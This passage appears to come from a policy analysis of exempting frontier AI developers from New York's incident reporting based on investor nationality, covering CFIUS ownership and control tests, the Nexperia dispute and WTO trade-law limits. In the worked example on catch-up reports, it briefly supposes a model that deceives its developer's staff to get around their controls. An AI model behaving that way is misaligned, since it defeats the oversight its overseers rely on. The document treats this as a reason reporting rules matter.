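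The Affiliates Rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of a developer, the rule would cover both, although the listed company's share of the developer was only 25 percent. If the listed company owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the developer, the rule would cover neither, although the listed company's share of the developer was 49 percent. The way an owner arranges its stake can therefore keep a developer outside the rule even when the stake is larger. The rule excludes companies organised in the United States, even if a listed party owns all of them.

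The rule is suspended through January 10, 2027. The United States stopped applying it on November 10, 2025, and China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports in return, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. On November 9, 2026, the Bureau extended the suspension to match an extension of the two countries' trade truce. It did not change or withdraw the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so the restrictions will return after January 10 unless the Bureau acts again.

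In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The limit applies wherever the customer operates. It is a private sales policy rather than a reporting duty or an export rule, but it depends on the same kind of information about owners.

The two 50 percent rules can give opposite results. If a Chinese retailer that isn't on any American list owned 60 percent of a software company in Singapore, Anthropic would refuse to sell to the software company, but the Affiliates Rule wouldn't cover it. If a Chinese company on the Entity List owned exactly half of a joint venture in France, the Affiliates Rule would cover the venture. The venture would fall just below Anthropic's percentage limit, but Anthropic might still refuse to sell to it if the Chinese company controlled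 it.

Anthropic's limit also depends on where a company's owners are headquartered, so a Chinese group that moved its head office to Singapore might no longer count as Chinese. When Manus moved there in 2025, it could use Anthropic's models. If companies based in China have since bought more than half of Manus, the limit would bar it from using the models.

Neither 50 percent rule would be strict enough for an exemption. Both apply only when untrusted owners hold at least half of a company, so a developer with a 45 percent Chinese shareholder would pass. That threshold may be reasonable for a rule that cuts a company off from American technology, but being denied an exemption is a milder consequence, so a legislature could use the CFIUS thresholds or stricter ones.

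The Affiliates Rule and the excepted-investor test also treat unknown owners differently. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much must investigate further or apply for a licence. Otherwise, an unidentified shareholder doesn't stop the sale. A company that wants excepted-investor status has to account for 80 percent of its ownership, so any shareholder it can't identify effectively counts against it. Counting unidentified shareholders against the company is probably the better default for an AI reporting exemption, because the developer gains from the exemption and has the best access to its own ownership records.

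### Investment funds

Owners are especially hard to identify when they invest through a fund. The investors, called limited partners, put money into the fund, and the general partner decides what to buy. When the fund invests in an AI developer, the developer's share register normally names only the fund. The limited partners may themselves be funds with their own investors, and their agreements often keep investors' names confidential.

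CFIUS has reasons to treat most limited partners as passive. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* even lets a foreign limited partner sit on a fund's advisory board without triggering CFIUS's power to review small investments, provided the general partner is not foreign and manages the fund alone. The limited partner also must not control the fund's investments, choose or dismiss the general partner by itself, or get non-public technical information about the companies the fund owns.

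These conditions address control, but an exemption based on ownership can also miss foreign money invested through a domestic fund. Suppose a London fund holds 30 percent of a British developer, and five unrelated private investors from five Gulf and Asian countries each supply a fifth of the fund's money. The fund exists under British law and its general partner works in London, so its whole 30 percent counts as qualifying ownership. If officials instead divide the stake among the investors in proportion, each indirectly holds 6 percent of the developer, below the 10 percent limit.

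If British individuals held another 50 percent and unrelated foreign investors with less than 10 percent each held the rest, the developer would have 80 percent qualifying ownership on paper, even though half the money behind it would come from people outside the listed states. The rule could also reject a harmless fund. A fund with only British investors and a London manager would not qualify if it were registered in the Cayman Islands, which the CFIUS list leaves out.

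The CFIUS rules are meant to reach the people behind nominal holders, so they count both direct and indirect ownership, including holdings through agents. In one official example, a foreign-owned company secretly gives an American citizen money to buy a US business on its behalf, and CFIUS can review the purchase even though the buyer on paper is American. But officials first have to discover the arrangement, and public registers may not help. Britain's register of people with significant control generally starts at holdings of more than 25 percent, so someone who holds 12 percent of a developer through a fund would not usually appear.

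An AI regulator could ask for the names of everyone who ultimately holds 10 percent or more of a developer, and for the home countries of a fund's smaller investors. It would need the same information about American companies if Australia exempted them, since funds linked to Gulf governments have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. A fund that refused to identify its investors could still invest in the developer, but its stake would count as non-qualifying.

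### Control without ownership

Someone can control a company while owning little or none of it. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses it. That power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or other means.

In the regulation's examples, a private equity fund with 7 percent of the votes controls a company because it can end the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent also has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its other rights are ordinary protections for minority shareholders, nor does an investor with 20 percent that has permanently agreed to stay passive.

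Ordinary protections include the right to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS allows these because they defend small investors against a majority that might sell the company cheaply or issue itself new shares. The British developer would still pass if the Emirati fund had only these rights, but it would fail if the fund could also veto the dismissal of the chief executive, even with the same ownership.

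Control of a fund can also depend on the partners' rights rather than the size of their stakes. In another of the regulation's examples, a general partner with 2 percent of a fund controls it alone, although two limited partners hold 49 percent each. If the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

A board test would catch some of these arrangements but miss others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors although it has no financial stake. Counting the directors' nationalities would not show who had chosen them, so an official would need to read the company's constitution and shareholder agreements.

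Loans raise a similar problem. A lender may require a developer to get its consent before spending heavily or borrowing more, and may be able to take shares or assets if the developer stops paying. CFIUS can review a foreign takeover that results from a default. Before a default, whether the lender has control depends on what the loan agreement lets it decide.

A supplier can influence a developer without having any formal say in its decisions. Many developers rent their computing power from a few cloud companies. If one of those companies threatened to cut off access, the developer might have little choice but to comply. The CFIUS definition is broad enough to include some such contracts, but it sets no threshold for how much dependence amounts to control.

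Governments can also control companies they don't own. In one CFIUS example, a foreign company belongs entirely to an American corporation whose owners are all US nationals, but the law of the country where it is based gives that country's government the right to appoint its board. CFIUS treats the company as foreign because of that right. Officials could find such a power by reading the law, whereas the travel ban on Manus's founders did not depend on any right over the company.

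A shareholder might be able to stop a developer's incident report if it sets the rules for handling confidential technical information or can dismiss the staff who investigate incidents. Some other kinds of control, such as the power to block the sale of the developer's offices, give it little influence over reporting. The CFIUS definition of control already includes power over confidential technical information and over employees with access to sensitive technology, so a drafter could use those parts of it.

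A developer could then certify, as the parties to a CFIUS filing do, that it had described its owners and their rights accurately. The penalties for lying would discourage a company from hiding a shareholder's veto. They would be less useful if a foreign government had threatened a founder's family, because the founder might sign a false certification anyway.

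## What happens when ownership or control changes

A developer that qualifies for an exemption today may not qualify next year, because it can be sold, issue shares to new investors or move its head office after a government has exempted it from reporting. Officials would then have no record of the models it built while exempt, although the new owners would have the models.

Governments can sometimes undo an acquisition years later. Kirkland & Ellis describes two American cases. In 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui International to sell Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department is suing to enforce the order. In January 2026 Trump blocked the 2024 purchase of EMCORE's chip production assets in New Jersey by HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company. The sale of an AI developer would be harder to fully undo than the sale of a factory, because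 a court can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights.

### The three-year rule for investors

Under the CFIUS regulation that the US Treasury issued in 2020, a company that stops meeting certain conditions within three years after a deal loses its excepted status retroactively to the completion date. CFIUS can then review an investment that was previously outside its jurisdiction. Individual investors must also keep qualifying for three years after a deal.

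The three years start at completion, which eCFR's *Completion date* defines as the earliest date on which any ownership interest passes, including a contingent one such as a right to convert a loan into shares. If a Canadian fund buys 8 percent of a chip designer in three instalments, the three years start with the first instalment.

For a company, the rule covers where it is organised, where its managers run it, and the nationality of its directors and board observers. It also covers false statements to CFIUS, breaches of an agreement with CFIUS or an order from it, and action against the investor by the President. It does not cover the ownership conditions, which limit each non-qualifying holder to 10 percent and require qualifying owners to hold at least 80 percent. A month after its deal, the Canadian fund could therefore sell 40 percent of itself to a Chinese investor and keep its status,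 as long as its registration, management and board still qualified. If the Chinese investor bought half, it would become a parent of the fund, and the fund would probably lose its status.

An investor keeps its status if the only change is that its home state has left the list. This is fair because the investor could not have prevented the removal and the deal has already closed. A developer's exemption is different because it covers reports that fall due later. A legislature could require reports from the day a developer's country leaves the list without penalising the developer for not reporting earlier.

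The CFIUS rule's time limit and backdating would also work badly for AI reports. A developer might still be running a model, or selling access to it, in the fourth year. And if New York cancelled an exemption retroactively from its first day, the developer would immediately be in breach of the 72-hour deadline for every incident it had lawfully not reported. It would be fairer to set a new deadline for information from the exempt period.

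### Five new shares for every hundred

In the ownership tests example, qualifying owners hold 82 percent of the British developer's shares, and a French and an Emirati fund hold 9 percent each. If the developer raises money for a training run by issuing five new shares for every 100 existing ones, all to the Emirati fund, that fund's stake rises to 13.3 percent and the qualifying owners' stake falls to 78.1 percent. The developer then fails both ownership conditions, even though none of its British, Canadian or American owners has sold a share.

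A much smaller share issue would have been enough. The fund reaches 10 percent after about 1.1 new shares per hundred original shares, and qualifying ownership drops below 80 percent after 2.5. Reversing the change would take far more shares. For every hundred original shares, the developer could get back to 80 percent qualifying ownership by issuing another 10 to British investors, but would have to issue more than 35 to bring the Emirati fund below 10 percent.

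The three-year rule would not cover this change, because the developer now fails only the two conditions that CFIUS does not retest. A legislature that copied the rule would leave the developer exempt. To prevent that, it would need to apply the ownership conditions for as long as the exemption lasts.

Suppose New York had done that, and the developer earns more than $500 million a year. Its exemption begins on March 1, 2027. In October it finishes training a model with more than 10^26 operations and starts using it internally. In February 2028 its staff find that the model has been deceiving them to get around their controls, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. Because the developer is still exempt, it owes New York no report. On June 1, 2028, it issues the new shares and the exemption ends.

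The table shows what it would have to file under three possible designs. The 72-hour and three-month deadlines come from New York's law, and the other deadlines are only suggestions.

| Date in 2028 | Reports only from the day the exemption ends | Catch-up report | Records kept throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | New incidents become reportable within 72 hours | Same | Same |
| June 15 | Statement of its owners | Statement of its owners and a list of its models above the threshold | The same statement and list, with the incident account and risk summaries it wrote while exempt |
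| August 30 | Nothing | Report on each existing model and on past incidents | Answers to officials' questions about the records |
| September 1 | First quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Same | Same |

If reports are due only from June 1, officials might first read about the model in the September summary, and might never learn about the deception. The developer would also have a reason to time its share issue carefully. If staff learned about an incident on May 30, New York's 72-hour reporting period would start before the exemption ended, and the developer could argue that it never had a duty to report the incident.

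A catch-up report would cover the February incident, but six months late. Its quality would depend on what people had written down at the time and whether they still worked at the company. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in old training runs because it had kept the logs. A company with no reporting duties might delete such logs to save on storage.

Under the third design, an exempt developer would write the same incident accounts and summaries as other developers but keep them on file. This would preserve the evidence, but the exemption would save much less effort because the developer would still have to investigate. A drafter could extend New York's existing, modest record-keeping rule in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires a developer that redacts a document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five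 years.

Requiring both records and a short catch-up report seems the best of these options. But hospitals get no warning from records that only the developer holds, so a legislature could not make up for waiving urgent incident reports by requiring good record-keeping.

### Nexperia

Control of Nexperia has changed twice while it remained a Dutch company with its head office in Nijmegen. It was part of the Dutch chip company NXP until a group of Chinese investors bought it in 2017. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, took control in 2019. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, so it would owe no AI safety reports, and the laws in its case concern acquisitions and the supply of goods.

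In July 2021 Nexperia raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory, from 14 percent to 100 percent. Britain's National Security and Investment Act was not yet fully in force, so Nexperia had no duty to notify the government, but ministers could review the deal afterwards. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory because they were concerned that technology and know-how might leave the site. The American company Vishay completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024.

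The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia in September 2025, using an emergency law on the supply of goods. It cited "serious governance shortcomings", according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three non-Chinese board members. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the government said it wanted to stop Nexperia moving operations to China. A Dutch court separately removed Wingtech's control of the company.

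China responded by temporarily banning exports of Nexperia's chips, which left carmakers short. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in place and Wingtech did not regain control, although Cybernews describes the suspension as giving control back to China.

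The dispute has since spread to more courts. In September 2026 Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech also has an $8 billion claim against the Dutch government. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of Nexperia's own Chinese units. Wingtech says Nexperia is seeking $2 billion.

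That month the Dutch court also ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Meanwhile, a court in Dongguan barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, according to a Wingtech filing cited in Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

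Nexperia's court-appointed managers are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the managers proposed that it keep the Chinese operations and only a minority stake in the rest. The managers deny planning to divide the company.

An exemption based on Dutch incorporation would have stayed in place through both changes of owner and Zhang's attempt to remove directors. If Britain had already required notifications in 2021 but exempted Dutch buyers, Nexperia could have bought the Newport factory without notifying the government. Ministers could still have called the deal in, but they would have had to find out about it themselves. Dutch incorporation did give a Dutch court authority over the company, though that authority has had little practical effect in Dongguan.

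An ownership test would have excluded Nexperia from the start. A control test would be harder to apply today, because Wingtech owns the company, managers appointed in Amsterdam run it, and its Chinese units operate separately. Control also did not pass from one side to the other on a single date. To handle such cases, the rule could suspend an exemption whenever a court or government is contesting who controls the developer.

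The case also shows a weakness in relying on a developer's own records. In October 2026 Nexperia said it had received no substantive response to its requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). If an AI developer kept its incident files at a subsidiary and then lost control of that subsidiary, it might be unable to write a catch-up report. Requiring developers to keep a second copy in the country that granted the exemption, perhaps with an auditor, would reduce that risk.

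### Deals that leave the shareholders in place

A company can take on most of an AI developer's staff and license its models without buying shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI company, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection stayed a separate company with its own shareholders. Britain's competition regulator decided it could treat the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it.

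Suppose an Emirati company made a similar deal with the British developer, licensing its best model and hiring 60 of its 80 researchers. The developer would keep its exemption because its shareholders, head office and board would not change. But the people who knew how the model misbehaved would now work for a company outside the trusted countries.

The Emirati company might not have to report either, because New York's duties fall on companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to. A company that only licenses or buys finished weights has done neither. If it then fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations, the original training run still counts toward the model's total, but the buyer itself has used only a hundredth of the threshold. The law's wording is open to argument, but the buyer is probably not a frontier developer.

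The seller remains a frontier developer because it trained the model. It must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the Act does not make clear whether that includes a model it has sold. Even if it does, the seller may never hear about an incident on the buyer's computers. This gap exists even without an exemption, but an exemption would make it worse because officials might not have known about the model before the sale.

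Companies can also split a training run within a corporate group. The British developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for the first half of a run in London, then have a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi use the same number for the second half. The finished model would exceed the 10^26 threshold, though neither company would have reached it alone. New York partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so officials could treat the two companies as one developer.

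They would then have to decide whether that developer was exempt. The CFIUS conditions do not extend to a company's subsidiaries, so the London company would pass even if all its training took place in Abu Dhabi. The subsidiary would fail if it applied by itself. A drafter could avoid the problem by exempting a model only if every company that trained it qualifies, and by ending the exemption when the weights, or most of the team that built the model, go to a company that doesn't qualify.

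### New York's ownership statements

New York will collect some of the information needed to notice changes in ownership or control. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent.

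The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. The model-ownership provision is useful because it covers a sale of weights that leaves the developer's shareholders unchanged. It is less clear whether it covers a licence, since the developer still owns a model it licenses. The list of former owners would help officials spot an investor that sold its stake shortly before the developer filed.

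But the statement might not reveal the change in the British developer's ownership. The French and Emirati funds each held 9 percent before the share issue and hold 8.6 and 13.3 percent respectively after it, so both would be on the list before and after. The Act requires owners' names but not the size of their stakes, so the new list could be identical to the old one, and the developer could argue that nothing had changed materially. The office that receives the statements can require more information, so it could fix this by asking for percentages.

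Listed companies are a bigger gap. A developer listed on the London Stock Exchange would not have to name a Chinese shareholder with a 45 percent stake. The Act also doesn't require developers to disclose owners' home countries, directors' nationalities or investors' veto rights, all of which an exemption modelled on the CFIUS test would need. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file a statement.

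*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the office can, after a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or correct false information. Over a full year, that comes to $365,000 for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can seek larger penalties. Losing an exemption might worry a developer more than the daily fine.

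If New York did create an exemption, it should still require ownership statements from exempt companies, and an updated statement before any change takes effect. American investment screening can be stricter. Kirkland & Ellis note that some CFIUS agreements let the government approve or refuse future ownership changes. A lighter rule would require thirty days' notice. Under that rule, the British developer would have had to tell the office about its share issue by May 2, 2028, and officials could have asked about its existing models before the Emirati fund received its new shares.

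## Checking an exemption against trade agreements and constitutional limits

The simplest exemption would read, "Developers headquartered in listed countries need not report." Suppose New York added that clause to its RAISE Act and copied CFIUS's list of four excepted states, which includes Canada but not Singapore. A Toronto developer that sells model access in Manhattan could then stop filing incident reports and quarterly summaries, while a Singapore developer selling a similar model to the same customers would still have to file them.

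Singapore could complain that the United States had broken its World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations under the *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* (1994). Article II requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that a member must extend any advantage it gives one country's suppliers to like suppliers from every other member. Article XVII requires national treatment, which means that a member must treat foreign suppliers at least as well as like domestic ones, but only in sectors listed in its schedule of commitments.

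### Whether GATS covers model access

GATS applies to government measures that affect trade in services. These include measures by regional and local governments, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, so the US government would have to defend New York's clause.

A developer that serves Manhattan customers from computers in Toronto supplies a service across a border. If it opens a subsidiary in New York, it supplies the service through a commercial presence. GATS covers both, even when the service is delivered over the internet. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, applied the agreement to online betting that companies in Antigua offered to Americans.

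Selling access to a model most resembles data processing, which is a computer service. The classification is less clear if a customer downloads the weights, because WTO members have never settled whether software delivered online is a good or a service. A most-favoured-nation rule would probably apply either way, since the WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, also contains one.

Classification matters more for national treatment. The United States and the EU listed computer services in schedules they wrote in the 1990s, and those commitments may extend to AI models, though both could argue that they don't. In 2009 the United States itself persuaded the Appellate Body that China's old commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online.

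### Like developers and Argentina's list

Article II protects only "like" services and suppliers. The best guide to the meaning of "like" is a dispute between Panama and Argentina, which also involved a list of favoured countries.

Argentina's Decree No. 589 of 2013 classified countries as "cooperative" or "non-cooperative" on tax. White & Case explain that a country could become cooperative by agreeing to exchange tax information with Argentina and doing so effectively, or by starting negotiations on an agreement. Argentina applied eight tax, financial and registration measures more strictly to suppliers from non-cooperative countries. For example, it taxed some interest payments to them more heavily and restricted their access to its reinsurance market.

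Argentina had classified Panama as non-cooperative for years. After the WTO set up a panel to hear Panama's complaint, Argentina reclassified it as cooperative, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange tax information and were not negotiating one. The panel found that Argentina's classification did not match its actual ability to get tax information.

The panel decided that suppliers from the two groups of countries were "like" because the difference in treatment was "due to origin". Argentina appealed, and in April 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding. It held that likeness depends on whether the services and suppliers compete with each other. A panel normally has to examine evidence such as the characteristics of the services and what customers prefer. It can presume likeness without that evidence only if a measure distinguishes between suppliers exclusively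 by origin.

The panel had said that a country's place on the list depended on its "regulatory framework", and had never found that origin was the only basis for Argentina's distinction. It had then given up on comparing the suppliers because doing so was too difficult. The Appellate Body said the panel should have assessed Argentina's evidence that access to tax information affected customers' preferences.

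The Appellate Body said it had "taken no view" on whether the suppliers were in fact "like", and it made no recommendation to Argentina, as Third World Network reported. A government therefore can't cite the case as proof that a list based on cooperation is lawful. The article *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* argues that the Appellate Body reached the right result for the wrong reasons and that its approach to likeness invites more litigation.

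New York's test clause would be easier to attack than Argentina's decree. It gives no criterion for listing a country, so a panel could well find that it distinguishes exclusively by origin and presume that the Toronto and Singapore developers are "like" suppliers. New York could reply that a company's headquarters is not its origin, because origin under GATS depends mainly on where a company is legally constituted and who owns or controls it. The panel would then have to compare the two developers, and would probably still find them "like" because they sell similar models to the same customers.

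The next question is whether Singapore's developer gets less favourable treatment. The Appellate Body made clear in the Argentine case that treatment is less favourable if a measure changes the conditions of competition to the detriment of the foreign supplier. The government's reasons for the measure count only if it invokes one of the treaty's exceptions. The Singapore developer has to investigate incidents, write reports and risk penalties, and its Toronto competitor doesn't, so the clause probably breaches Article II.

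National treatment is less of a problem at first, because American developers would still have to report and New York would be treating the Singapore developer no worse than a domestic one. But the legislature might add the United States to its list of exempt countries so that the Brooklyn laboratory isn't at a disadvantage to its exempt rival in Toronto. The Singapore developer would then be worse off than American developers too, and the clause would probably breach Article XVII as well as Article II.

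Under a note to Article XVII of GATS, a government doesn't have to make up for disadvantages that come from a supplier's foreign character, such as having to translate its files into English. The note would not excuse the extra reports, because New York's own law would impose them.

### Trade agreements, recognition and health

Article V of the General Agreement on Trade in Services lets countries give each other better treatment under a trade agreement that covers a substantial range of services. The United States has broad agreements with Canada and Australia but not with Britain or New Zealand. A stand-alone waiver for AI reports would cover far too few services to qualify.

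An exemption inside a broad agreement would also be hard to limit by ownership. Article V entitles a company from any WTO member to the agreement's benefits if it is formed under the law of one of the parties and has substantive business operations there. A Chinese group with a real laboratory in Toronto could therefore use its Canadian subsidiary to claim an exemption meant for Canadian companies, unless the government could rely on another exception.

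Under Article VII, a member may recognise requirements that a supplier has met in another country. It may do this for some countries and not others, but it must give the others an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their requirements deserve recognition. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries. The test clause would fail because it exempts developers regardless of what they have reported at home and gives Singapore no way to apply.

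Recognition is also an imperfect fit for AI reports. Article VII concerns standards for authorising, licensing or certifying suppliers, and a frontier developer doesn't need a licence. The closest thing to a licence is the disclosure statement that large developers must file to operate in New York. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours looks less like a condition of authorisation.

Article XIV contains general exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, to maintain public order, or to secure compliance with other lawful rules. New York could argue that incident reports help protect life. But it would have to justify requiring them from Singapore while waiving them for Canada, because the exceptions don't allow arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail.

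Brazil lost a similar argument in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc because it had lost a case before a Mercosur tribunal, a reason unrelated to health. The Appellate Body held that the exemption made the ban unjustifiably discriminatory, even though few tyres had entered under it.

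A list based on intelligence sharing would have the same weakness, because it has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is.

### The security exception

A government with an allied-country list would probably rely on national security instead. Article XIV bis of GATS lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to services that supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATT's security exception is nearly identical, so rulings on goods are a good guide to how a panel would read Article XIV bis.

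The first ruling on the security exception came in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on road and rail traffic. From 2016 Russia made goods travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan enter through Belarus, with extra seals and registration cards, and banned some goods altogether. Russia argued that invoking the security exception removed the panel's jurisdiction, and it did not defend the restrictions in detail (WTO, 2019).

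The panel disagreed, and *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its reasoning. The words "which it considers" give a government discretion over whether its action is necessary. If they also let the government decide whether it was in one of the listed situations, the list would serve no purpose. A panel can therefore check for itself whether there is a war or an emergency, and whether the government acted during it.

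The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political or economic differences do not qualify unless they give rise to defence, military or public order interests. Russia still won because, according to the abstract of *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in such an emergency since 2014. A government must also explain its security interest in good faith, and its action must be a plausible way to protect that interest.

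In December 2022 WTO panels applied this approach to the United States in two sets of cases. The first concerned President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, which China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged. The panels found no emergency in international relations. They also found that the United States had broken the most-favoured-nation rule by exempting certain countries from the tariffs. The test clause would create a similar exemption.

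The other case concerned labels. In August 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, US customs officials announced that goods from Hong Kong would have to be marked "China". The panel found that this treated Hong Kong's products less favourably than those of other places (*United States–Origin Marking Requirement*). It rejected the security defence because the United States had not shown an emergency (WTO, 2022). According to the South China Morning Post, the panel accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but said the situation had not reached a "threshold of requisite gravity".

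The United States rejects this reasoning and argues that the exception is self-judging, meaning that each government decides for itself when it applies. The US Trade Representative's office told the Hong Kong panel in its *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) that such decisions rest on a political and subjective judgment reserved for each member. After losing the case, the United States said it did not intend to remove the labelling requirement, according to Asia Financial.

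The American position in 1947 was harder to reconcile with this. Weiler and colleagues show that when the Dutch delegate asked what the draft exception meant, an American negotiator replied that a general exception for security measures would "permit anything under the sun". He said the drafters had tried to limit the exception. He had in mind the emergency before the United States entered the Second World War, when the country already controlled its trade tightly.

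If panels keep to their approach, an exemption for allies would rarely fit the security exception. Ukraine could probably refuse lighter treatment to Russian developers. The United States would find it harder to justify refusing it to Chinese developers, because the panels have required more than rivalry. A short list of allies would also exclude Swiss and Singaporean developers, and the United States would have almost no case for this because it has no crisis with either government.

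The clause also has a plausibility problem. It would give officials less information about trusted developers and no more about untrusted ones. A government would have to explain how receiving fewer reports from Canada protects it, and saving its officials a little time is a weak justification.

### Enforcement and the talks on most-favoured-nation treatment

Singapore might win before a panel without getting a binding ruling, because the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which can't currently hear cases. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The United States made such appeals in both the tariff and labelling cases in January 2023.

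Other members are more exposed. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, China and Singapore have joined an arrangement under which arbitrators hear their appeals, so China could get a binding ruling against the EU if the EU exempted American developers. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing, so it could act against the United States even without a final decision.

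A foreign developer couldn't use GATS to challenge New York's clause in an American court. The statute that brought the WTO agreements into American law lets only the federal government sue to invalidate a state law for breaching them. The federal government could use that power if it disliked New York's list, though it would be relying on agreements it has criticised.

The United States has been trying to change the most-favoured-nation rule. In December 2025 it told other WTO members that the principle no longer suited the times. The US Trade Representative's office repeated the point in a report before the March 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon. According to Nandi's *Ahead of WTO's 14th ministerial meet, USTR pushes rethink in MFN norm*, the office called for a frank conversation about linking the principle to reciprocity, and endorsed the criticism that the principle had become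 a "straightjacket" that lets countries free-ride. The EU has also called for a broader debate on the balance of rights and commitments.

Members have since made non-discrimination part of "foundational issues", one of four tracks of reform talks. Malaysia's ambassador coordinates that track. WTO (2026) described a shift towards more substantive discussion at a session on October 23. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) gives a much gloomier account, reporting that members are still debating how to talk about reform and that any outcome is aimed at the next ministerial conference, in 2028. Separate talks on settling disputes have also moved slowly, and in September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history.

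A drafter shouldn't count on the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS changing soon. Under the agreement that created the WTO, an amendment to that rule takes effect only if every member accepts it, so any member left off the trusted lists could block it.

### Rewriting the clause

The legislature could replace its list of countries with a test based on how a developer is supervised: "A developer need not file a report here if it must give the same information to another authority that meets our published criteria. A developer from any country may apply."

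This changes who benefits, because a company's headquarters would no longer matter. If the Singapore developer also sells its model in France, it owes incident reports to the EU's AI Office and could apply for the exemption on that basis. The Toronto developer couldn't apply if it sold only in North America and no other authority required equivalent reports.

The clause would no longer distinguish exclusively by origin, so a panel would have to compare the developers properly. In the Argentine appeal, the United States similarly argued that the decree did not discriminate by national origin alone, because it set criteria for exchanging tax information and applied them to territories and tax regimes as well as countries.

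Even with the new wording, a panel could still find that the developers are "like". Customers may not care which regulator receives a developer's incident reports, and a panel could then decide that a developer from a country without AI supervision competes with an exempt one and gets worse treatment. New York would then need an exception, but it would have a much better argument under Article XIV than Brazil had over its tyres. The difference in treatment would follow from the law's purpose of making sure that a competent authority learns about dangerous incidents.

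New York would have to apply its criteria consistently. Argentina undermined its own list by giving Panama a better status without the required agreement. New York could make the same mistake if it accepted reports filed with California, which allows 15 days for most incidents, but refused to recognise a foreign regulator because its deadline was longer than 72 hours.

An exemption should also avoid requiring other countries to copy the exempting country's law. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States in effect required other countries to adopt its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised approach in 2001.

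| Test | Clause with a country list | Clause based on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Are the developers like? (Article II) | Probably presumed, since only origin separates them | A panel must compare them, and may still find them like |
| Is treatment less favourable? (Article II) | Yes, for developers from unlisted countries | Possibly, for developers that no equivalent authority supervises |
| National treatment (Article XVII) | Breached if American developers are also exempt | Safer if domestic and foreign authorities face the same criteria |
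| Recognition (Article VII) | Fails, because unlisted countries can't apply | Better fit, though reporting is not a licence |
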